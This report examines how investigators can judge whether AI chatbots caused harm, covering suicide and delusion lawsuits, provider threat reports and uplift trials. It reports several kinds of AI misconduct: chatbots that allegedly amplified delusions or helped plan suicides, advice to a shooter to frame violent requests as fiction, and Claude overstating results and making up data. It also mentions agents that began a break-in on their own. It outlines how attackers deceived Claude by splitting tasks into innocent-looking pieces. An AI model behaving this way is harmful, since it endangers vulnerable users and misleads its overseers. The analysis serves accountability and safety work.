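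Checking whether the harm subsides after the person stops using the model is most informative for delusions, because the person survives and the belief may fade. But someone in a psychotic crisis tends to lose access to their phone and start antipsychotic medication on the same day, so it is hard to tell which change caused any improvement. The Naranjo instructions give no point for improvement after treatment of an underlying disease, and that rule seems right here too.

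None of the ten questions covers what the chatbot wrote. Unlike the tablets in a packet, which are all the same, a chatbot's text depends on what each user typed, so the investigator also has to look for distinctive details that the person took from that text.

### When a free decision breaks the chain

The legal scholars Hart and Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the causal chain, so they did not count mere opportunities as causes. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reasoned similarly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). A man had supplied heroin to an adult who injected it himself and died. The court quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the victim had made his own informed choice.

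American courts have traditionally treated suicide in the same way, as an act that ends the responsibility of anyone whose earlier conduct contributed to it. The moral idea behind this is attractive because it holds adults responsible for what they do. But a suicide can fail to be free, deliberate or informed, and courts have ruled in several situations that it does not end that earlier responsibility.

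One is when the defendant's wrongdoing damaged the person's judgment. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory accident left a worker severely depressed, and he took his life about six years later. The House of Lords held the employer liable for the death. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a chatbot deepened a delusion and that the delusion, not a free choice, led to the injury.

Another is when the defendant had a duty to guard against the act itself. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), London police knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk and failed to take proper care. The court held them liable for his death even though he was of sound mind, but halved the damages because of his own part in it. It would make little sense to impose a duty to prevent an act and then excuse every breach because the act occurred. The same reasoning applies to crimes by third parties when the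 risk of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

Encouragement can also be enough. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for the death of her boyfriend, whom she had urged towards suicide by text message for weeks. The judge based the verdict on what she did after her boyfriend abandoned his attempt, when she told him by phone to go back to it and then called nobody for help, rather than on the weeks of messages. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The case suggests looking closely at moments of hesitation in a chatbot transcript, because a reply to a person who is wavering is much more likely to have made a difference than the same words sent a month earlier.

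The user's age and any mental illness matter throughout, because they weaken the claim that the user's decision was free and informed. Foreseeability also matters, and a provider that has built a filter for suicidal messages can hardly claim that it didn't foresee them.

An incident report can leave open who is to blame. Under the EU's rules, harm can be reportable even when a person's decision came between the model and the harm. The report should therefore include that decision as one step in the chain of events, along with whatever is known about how freely the person made it.

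### Raine and Garcia

No court appears to have found yet that a chatbot caused a death in any of the cases below. The record so far consists mostly of allegations, companies' answers, and transcript excerpts chosen by one side or the other.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* states that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that by January ChatGPT was discussing methods with him, and that by April it was helping him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

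The second number is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The flags are stronger evidence, though on a different point, because they suggest that OpenAI's own systems had detected the danger.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also blamed his "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress, and argued that he had tried to get round the safeguards. *OpenAI says teen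 violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide* reports OpenAI's further claims that he broke its terms of use, that a higher dose of a medicine had by his own account made him suicidal, and that he had told ChatGPT that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

These points do different work in a causal analysis:

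- The medicine is a genuine alternative cause, and an investigator would need the prescription dates and a psychiatrist's opinion.
- The earlier suicidal thoughts show that ChatGPT did not start them. They may equally have made him more susceptible to what it generated.
- If nobody else was listening, the chatbot's replies probably mattered more to him.
- A breach of the terms of use bears on blame and has no effect on whether the output contributed.

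OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check which side has quoted them fairly. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families' cases against OpenAI as still in a San Francisco court late in 2026, with no settled answer on whether the law can hold the company responsible.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a romantic character on the Character.AI app. In the last exchange, he wrote that he would come home to her, and the reply urged him to. His mother, Megan Garcia, presents this as encouragement to die. The reply does not explicitly mention death, and the model may have been continuing a love story. An investigator could record both readings and still conclude that the reply reached a boy in crisis at a very dangerous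 time.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she allowed product-liability claims about the app's design. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide causation. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial court will decide causation in this case.

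Jiao and colleagues use this death as a worked example. They code the main failure as overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, and add that the product did not direct him to crisis help. They point out that no single message has to cross a safety threshold for the whole relationship to end in harm. So a provider that checks only the last conversation, or only the messages its filter caught, could miss the product's contribution.

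### Delusion, medical advice and the states' suits

A man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He was already ill before the alleged harm, so the dispute will be about whether ChatGPT made his illness worse. Because he survived, doctors may be able to describe what happened when he stopped using ChatGPT, which investigators cannot learn in the Raine case.

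Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a different sort of decision, because the user did not choose to harm herself. A woman with epilepsy died in 2026, and her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. If the allegation is true, she relied on bad advice, as the woman in the stroke case did, so her decision was not informed. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, it would not break the causal chain between ChatGPT's advice and her death.

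On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped users with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users.

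An investigator should not count these as eight independent confirmations, since the text is largely the same. Claims about misleading the public also need less proof of causation than a wrongful-death claim. A state can win by showing that a statement about safety was false, without proving how a particular conversation affected a particular person.

### Attacks on other people

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. Another 27 were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). It is undisputed that OpenAI flagged and banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and that its staff debated telling the police but the company decided not to. The shooter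 later opened a second account. After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter saying he was "deeply sorry" about the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* summarises a complaint by the husband of an educational assistant who died at the school. He alleges that OpenAI's investigations team twice recommended a referral to the police, that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent requests as fiction, and that the last message arrived on the day of the attack in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

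OpenAI replies that its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. In its motion to dismiss the suits, it says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. According to OpenAI, the shooter complained about newer versions in autumn 2025 and said she would switch to another company's model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

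If the last claim is right, the user's exposure to the first model was falling before the attack and a second model may have been involved, so an investigator would want that company's logs too. The 1,800 refusals are harder to interpret. They show that the safeguards often worked, but also that one person sent 1,800 requests the system flagged as unsafe, which makes harm look more foreseeable. The refusals also don't cancel out any answer that helped, so the main question is whether the other replies contained anything that went into the attack.

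Outsiders may soon be able to judge the Tumbler Ridge case better. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December, however, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to seal the conversations quoted in the lawsuits and allowed only narrow redactions. She has not ruled on liability, and a hearing on the motion to dismiss is scheduled for 11 February 2027.

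OpenAI is making a similar argument about the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI contends that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### What clinical and experimental studies add

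Early studies show that chatbots can produce dangerous replies, but have much less to offer on what those replies do to people.

In a study that Fortune (2025) describes, McBain and colleagues worked with psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to write 30 questions about suicide, graded by risk. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions and usually suggested contacting a helpline, a professional or a friend. They were inconsistent in answering slightly less direct risky questions. But the researchers asked single questions, while the cases in court involve months of conversation.

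Models seem to respond worse in longer conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted twelve-turn conversations in which a simulated user slides into a delusion. The models averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenging the belief) to 2 (amplifying it). They suggested help in about a third of the turns where it was called for, and never suggested it in 51 of the 128 conversations. Providers have since replaced most of these models, so an investigator should rerun the scripts on the version involved in the case rather than rely on the 2025 scores.

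Neither experiment included patients, for whom the best early evidence comes from medical records. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region and found 38 for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because doctors had no reason to ask about chatbots routinely. It could also be lower, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot about a delusion without the chatbot making it worse.

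For delusions, the answer to the first Naranjo question is therefore probably "reported, but not conclusively". A decisive trial would have to expose vulnerable people to replies that might harm them, and no ethics committee should approve it. Comparing versions of a model, or studying what happens after one is withdrawn, is more promising. Both are methods for studying large groups, as is estimating how many users would have died by suicide anyway.

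### Encouragement and failure to prevent

Two news reports from June 2026 seem to describe the same lawsuit against OpenAI by a mother whose daughter died by suicide. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) reports the claim that the chatbot's design led to the death. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports the claim that the chatbot did not do enough to prevent it. An investigator should assess these claims separately because they require different comparisons.

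To test encouragement, one takes the harmful reply out of the conversation and asks what would have happened without it. With an omission there is nothing to take out. One has to put something in, and the result depends on what that is. Suppose a user writes at two in the morning that she can't go on, and the chatbot responds with sympathy and then continues the poem she had asked for. There are several possible baselines:

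- No chatbot at all. The omission made nothing worse, unless she would otherwise have called a friend.
- The provider's own rule at the time. If it required a referral to crisis help, the product failed.
- What comparable products did. McBain and colleagues' results could help here, since they show what three of them managed in 2025.
- What a trained crisis volunteer would have done, such as asking directly whether she was safe.
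- An alert to a person who could intervene.

The provider's own rule is the best starting point, because it is written down and the provider evidently thought it achievable. But using only that rule would favor companies that promise little. A report should therefore also include the comparison with similar products, and state the baseline in the same sentence as the finding.

Common-law courts generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, but they recognise duties that come from a special relationship or from having created the danger. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person their patient seriously threatens. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court declined to impose a duty to prevent suicide on church counsellors who were not therapists. OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases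 that it has no duty like a psychotherapist's, and no court has settled the point. The plaintiffs can respond that a company which reads flagged conversations and has its own threshold for calling the police is not much like a stranger.

Even where there is a duty to act, it can be hard to link a failure to act to the harm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack only if the police had followed it up, found grounds to act, and taken action that still had an effect eight months later. If those steps had chances of 80%, 40% and 50%, figures invented for illustration, the probability of prevention would be 16%. Better evidence about local police practice could raise or lower that figure substantially. The allegation that ChatGPT gave advice on presenting violence as fiction concerns an action rather than an omission, and needs a separate finding. The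 ban on the first account, which did not keep the shooter off the service, also needs its own finding.

(Whatever the findings, California's reporting law would probably not have applied, because eight deaths and 27 injuries fall short of its threshold.)

### Grading a composite case

The following case combines features of several real ones with invented details. R. is 24 and has had treatment for depression for two years. He loses his job in February and smokes cannabis most weekends. On 2 March he tells a friend that his radio sounds wrong. On 9 March he starts asking a chatbot about it, at first for twenty minutes a day and by mid-April for five hours a day.

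In 64 replies, the chatbot addresses a user's growing belief that the neighbours are sending him messages. Of these, 41 support the belief, 14 are neutral and 9 suggest seeing a doctor, which he does not do. In one reply the chatbot calls the messages "the quiet channel", and in another it advises him not to tell his sister yet. On 18 April he writes that he hasn't slept for four nights. The provider's rules call for a referral at that point, but the chatbot only develops the theory. Two days later he seriously injures himself, leaving a note about the quiet channel.

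In hospital he has no phone and starts an antipsychotic, and the belief fades within ten days. In May he starts using the chatbot again and stops taking the antipsychotic in the same week, and the belief returns.

The odd idea about the radio came before the first conversation, so the investigator has to judge whether the chatbot made the belief worse. On the Naranjo scale, the belief worsened after he used the chatbot (+2), other causes could explain the worsening (−1), it was greater when he used the chatbot more (+1), and a psychiatrist observed it (+1). The recovery and the relapse add no points because he also started and stopped medication at those times. The total is 3, or "possible". If the investigator could rule out cannabis and treated the depression and the job loss as susceptibility factors, the answer on other causes would add two points instead of subtracting one, and the total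 would be 6, or "probable".

WHO-UMC also gives "possible" if the assessor applies it strictly, because either illness or cannabis could explain a psychosis. But neither tool has a place for the note. Cannabis might explain why R. became psychotic, but it cannot explain why his delusion had a name the chatbot made up. The chatbot's output was part of the belief he acted on, which is good evidence of contribution under a test like NESS, even though he might have become just as ill without it.

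The case therefore needs more than one grade, and a report could state the result like this:

> The model's replies probably helped the user's delusional belief grow, because they repeatedly supported it and his note repeats a term that first appears in the model's output. The replies possibly contributed to his injury on 20 April. Existing illness, cannabis, job loss and lack of sleep are other possible causes, and we cannot determine whether he would have been injured without the model. On 18 April the model did not refer him to help, contrary to the provider's rules. A referral might have prevented the injury, but he had not acted on nine earlier suggestions to see a doctor. We have not yet obtained toxicology results.

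Someone outside the company should grade the same file before seeing these results. If the two assessors reach different grades, the report should give both and state which question they disagreed on. In this case, that would very likely be the question about the cannabis.

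## Judging what a model added to a deliberate crime

R. had no plan when he first opened the chatbot, so the investigator had to ask whether it changed his mind. A blackmailer has usually decided to commit the crime before he logs in, so the investigator has to ask how much the model helped him, given that he may also have had other software, accomplices and years of practice.

Most of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which providers describe misuse they have detected and stopped. Most of these cases involve people who set out to do harm, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents began on their own.

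### How providers find and investigate misuse

An investigation usually starts when software flags suspicious activity or someone sends a tip. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and staff investigations had identified the accounts.

Single requests often reveal little, so OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. In an espionage campaign that year, the attackers split their operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), their sustained activity eventually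 exposed them.

Investigators then look for other accounts and websites that the same people control. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 news sites that looked independent but used the same hosting, which let staff trace them all to one account. Outsiders also help, as when a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

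Account records can also be misleading. An activist used stolen access keys to run a month-long campaign of attacks on European political parties and media, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It published a report on the attack about two months after detecting it. A ban may protect the next victim, but it can also prevent the provider from seeing the rest of the crime, since the offender may carry on with another company's model.

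### Questions that separate use from contribution

An investigator with the logs can work through five questions:

1. Which steps did the model carry out, and which did people?
2. Could the offender have done the model's steps without it?
3. How much time, skill or money did the model save?
4. Did it increase the number of victims or the harm to each, or only lower the offender's costs?
5. Did the output work?

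Much misuse happens well before anyone comes to harm. Of the 832 offenders whom Guru and colleagues studied, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move from computer to computer inside a victim's network. If a model only helped to write a program, the investigator still has to show that the offender used that program on the victim.

The best evidence of what offenders could have done without the model is probably what they did before they had it and how basic their questions to it were. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who fraudulently got remote jobs at technology companies and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without AI. If that is right, the model did work they could not have done themselves.

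Experts can also benefit. Guru and colleagues found that an offender's technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A provider therefore can't assume that a model added little just because its user was skilled.

Estimating how much a model helped an offender requires a baseline. Anthropic's 2026 report measures uplift in speed, scale and depth against having no AI. That measure includes help a rival model would also have given, so the offender's best alternative is a better baseline. Without a controlled experiment, the result will still be an estimate.

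Anthropic's risk score adds together the offender's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who built working malware but never used it can still score highly. That makes sense for deciding whom to watch, but the score can't replace the questions above, because a model can't be found to have caused harm unless harm occurred.

### One extortionist and seventeen organisations

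Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped to break into them and sorted the stolen files. It also used the victims' financial records to set the ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

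The offender had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some knowledge of how to carry out such attacks. Anthropic says the attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand, which is a weaker claim than saying they would be impossible. The argument that Claude contributed to the harm therefore depends mostly on how much it sped up the attacks. If the offender could have attacked four organisations that month without a model (an invented figure), the model accounts for the other thirteen, much as a model accounted for fifteen of the forty losses in the Danish fraud.

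The data theft succeeded against at least some of the organisations. Anthropic does not reveal whether anyone paid, so it is unknown whether the ransom notes worked. An incident report should list the two harms separately, recording the model's contribution to the loss of private data as well supported and its contribution to any financial loss as undetermined.

### The espionage campaign and the 80–90% figure

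In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. At the peak, there were thousands of requests, at several operations per second. No person can type commands that fast, so this is good evidence that nobody was directing each step.

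It is much weaker evidence for the percentage. Anthropic does not define a unit of work, and it gives Claude's share as a percentage of "tactical work" but the human share as a percentage of "total effort". In its two worked examples, Claude spent between one and six hours on tasks that took people between two and twenty minutes, which puts the human share of the time between 1% and 14%. Counting decisions instead of time would give people a far larger share, since they chose the targets, approved the attacks and settled which data to take. They also built the system that ran Claude, work that the estimate does not appear to include.

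Outsiders cannot check the calculation because Anthropic published neither logs nor a count of steps. AI CERTs, a certification company, says unnamed researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. A count of everything Claude did would also include its failures. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including logins that did not work.

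Even if the 85% figure were accurate, it would not mean that Claude was responsible for 85% of the harm. An accomplice who unlocks a door may do one minute's work in a three-hour burglary, but the burglary may be impossible without it. An incident report should use the percentage only to describe how the operation ran.

The degree of human control could matter more under California's SB 53, which addresses human oversight of cyberattacks. A lawyer could argue that a two-minute approval is meaningful oversight, or that it is a formality. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this campaign came close to the law's thresholds for casualties or damage.

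### Influence campaigns that did and didn't spread

The number of articles a model wrote for a propaganda campaign is a poor guide to the campaign's effect. Anthropic's 2026 report traces the 70 news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write or rewrite political stories for paying clients. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the content Anthropic identified drew little visible response, so the company placed the operation in Category Two of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far such content spreads.

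The operation at the radio station reached Category Four. Claude produced scripts and posts for it, but the station had been broadcasting long before and aired the material daily on FM. The staff could probably have written similar scripts more slowly on their own, but they would have had far fewer listeners without the transmitter.

OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one 4, the first time it had reported campaigns that it considered high-impact, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). Although the Russian campaign was rated higher, ChatGPT seems to have contributed fairly little to its public output. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence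 Operations* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

The operators ran a front research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for and seem to have produced much of the published research themselves. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. An investigator would need to know whether those claims relied on a document that ChatGPT had helped to make. The internal reports are weak evidence on this, because people writing to their bosses have a reason to exaggerate their success.

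The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The campaign's AI-written social media comments appear to have attracted little attention. The articles and comments need separate findings because ChatGPT may have influenced readers' beliefs if it helped with an article that an editor accepted, but it could not have done so through a comment that nobody noticed.

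### Are speed and scale enough?

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that the attackers' AI tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The agency found that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but also that they produced "an uplift in capability". Both findings can be true if the tools let one person carry out many more attacks without making new kinds of attack possible.

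A provider could argue that this is not a material contribution. Faster internet connections and rented servers also let criminals attack more people, and nobody reports the suppliers each time a customer commits fraud. The offender could have used another model or a free attack tool. A well-funded intelligence service could have assigned more staff, in which case the model saved it wages without changing the victims' losses. The NCSC also believes that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

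These objections are reasonable when the model only saved the offender money, but speed can also decide whether an attack succeeds. If a company's security staff review alerts every morning, they will probably catch an intruder who needs three days, but one who starts at ten in the evening and finishes by one may be gone before anyone looks. Anthropic describes an intrusion that went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

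Scale can determine who becomes a victim. A criminal who would not spend a week attacking a small charity may well attack it if a model can do the work in ten minutes. Anthropic likewise observes that automation makes "previously marginal targets viable". Criminals would otherwise have left these victims alone, so the model's contribution meets even the but-for test, unless another model would have made them just as easy to attack. The charity's poor security is also a cause of its loss, but it does not cancel the model's contribution.

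Speed and scale should count as a material contribution when the investigator can point to something they changed for victims: an extra victim, a larger theft, or the failure of a defence that would have stopped a slower attack. Saving the offender time or money is not enough by itself. This standard will usually be easier to meet when the offender is a lone criminal than when it is a state, because a state is more likely to have had the staff to do the same work without the model.

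Calling an operation "not novel" may also understate what the model added. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report relied on an entirely new technique. But the activist with the stolen keys used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and it worked on at least four sites. In those four cases, Claude did more than speed up familiar work. The NCSC's finding may also soon be out of date, since in December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

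### What threat reports leave out

Providers write threat reports to warn other companies and help defenders, but the reports leave out much that an investigator needs. They mostly keep victims anonymous and often don't record their losses. The ransom notes in the extortion report are simulated, so they are not evidence of the exact words Claude wrote.

The choice of cases is another problem. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are among the most notable it found and are not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues could include only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours offenders who gave the model a lot of work. Failed attempts get less space, though Anthropic acknowledges that most of the influence content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. Offenders whom a provider never caught do not appear.

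Each provider also sees only how its own models were used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different points in their work. If a second model wrote the program that broke into a network, the first provider's logs might contain only the ransom note. A provider's logs could also make its model look indispensable when the offender was getting the same answers from another model.

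Publishing such a report can make a company look vigilant and its model look capable, while a formal finding of contribution could expose it to lawsuits. Neither incentive proves that a report is wrong. But companies seldom volunteer incidents in other settings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them.

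A regulator should ask the provider for the full list of known targets, including those where the attack failed, and for the requests the model refused. The victims' security logs are just as important because they can show whether a step the model reported as complete had any effect.

### Scoring the espionage campaign

The espionage campaign is a good case for scoring because Anthropic describes what Claude and the human operators each did at every stage. The scores below use this scale:

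- 0: the model had no known part in the step
- 1: it saved effort, but the offender could have done the step about as well without it
- 2: it made the step much faster or larger than the offender could probably have managed otherwise
- 3: the offender could not have done the step by any other available means

| Step | Who did it | Did it work? | Likely alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | Yes | Not needed | 0 |
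| Building the attack system and deceiving Claude about its purpose | People | Yes, until Anthropic detected the campaign | Not needed | 0 |
| Surveying the targets' networks | Claude, almost unaided and at several targets at once | Yes, at some targets | Staff with the same public tools, covering fewer targets at a time | 2 |
| Finding weaknesses and breaking in | Claude, in 1–4 hours in Anthropic's example; a person approved the attack in 2–10 minutes | At a handful of about 30 targets | Skilled staff, more slowly | 2 |
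| Collecting passwords and moving through networks | Claude; people authorised access to the most sensitive systems | Partly; some logins that Claude reported were useless | Skilled staff, perhaps with fewer false results | 1 or 2 |
| Copying and sorting data | Claude, in 2–6 hours in Anthropic's example; a person approved what to take in 5–20 minutes | Yes, at some targets | Analysts, probably over several days | 2 |
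| Keeping records for other teams | Claude | Probably | Staff notes | 1 |

The "likely alternative" column is mostly inference. No step scores 3, because the group was well resourced and relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security tools. The scores of 2 assume that the group lacked the spare staff to attack so many organisations at once. They would drop to 1 if evidence showed that it had a large idle team, and would be better supported if only two or three people were found to have run the campaign.

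Adding the scores together would be a mistake, because several small savings do not amount to one indispensable step. The finding should instead rest on what the model contributed to the steps that led to the harm. Claude did most of the work of breaking into the compromised organisations and copying their data, so a report could record a material contribution to those thefts if the staffing assumption holds. It is unknown whether a slower, human-run campaign would have stolen data from the same organisations. The report should record the targets where the attack failed as near misses.

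## Measuring uplift and applying it to a case

In the scores for the espionage campaign, the column on what the attackers could have done without Claude was mostly inference. Researchers can measure the difference a model makes, at least for volunteers, by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes such an experiment, usually called an uplift study or uplift trial, as a randomised controlled trial of how access to AI affects people. The paper also warns that companies use "uplift" differently. OpenAI, for instance, has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, rather than for changes in what people can do.

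### How the design affects the result

In a typical trial, researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to a group with the model or a group without it. Both groups get the same task and time limit, and graders score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment lets researchers draw a causal conclusion. People who choose to use a model may be more motivated or skilled than people who don't, so simply comparing users with non-users would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the model.

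A model adds little for someone who can already do the task, and perhaps little for someone who can't follow its answers. Testers disagree about who gains most. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's tests, Anthropic reports that several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that people outside their own field may just miss its mistakes. But in the card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic reports that in chemistry the model helped users with more expertise more. A trial on undergraduates is therefore a poor guide to how much a model helped a trained chemist.

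The task matters too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with models did better on seven. On the eighth, they averaged 0.53 and the others 0.58, which is no real difference. The researchers suspect that this was because they had handed everyone the key scientific paper, so that nobody had to search for it. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to help.)

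A single trial can give different results depending on how it is scored. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Slightly fewer people in the group with models finished the core tasks, but that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

A trial's time limit also affects how much uplift it measures. In one exercise for Mythos 5, pairs of one biologist and one specialist in using language models designed a defence against a crop disease in 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If those estimates are right, the model would have looked indispensable in a trial with a one-week limit, but with a six-month limit everybody might have finished, whether or not they had the model.

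Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Anthropic usually removes them to measure the most help the model could give someone who bypassed them. That suits a case involving stolen weights or a successful jailbreak, but overstates the help an ordinary user got from a product that kept refusing. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

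Finally, volunteers need a reason to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that incentives may change performance dramatically, but a bonus also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

### What to compare the model with

The choice of comparison group probably matters more than all of these. Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task when using a model. The table uses invented figures to show what that result would mean with four comparison groups. The last column applies the earlier formula, 1 − 1/RR.

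| What the comparison group had | Success rate | Relative risk | Minimum share of successes that needed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 5% | 8 | 88% |
| The internet without AI | 20% | 2 | 50% |
| Last year's model | 30% | 1.3 | 25% |
| A rival's current model | 38% | 1.05 | 5% |

The model is equally useful in every row, but its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do, changes. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for comparing a model with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. That was reasonable for most novices in 2025. By late 2026 many people's most accessible alternative is another chatbot, and compared with that, almost any single model will seem to add very little risk.

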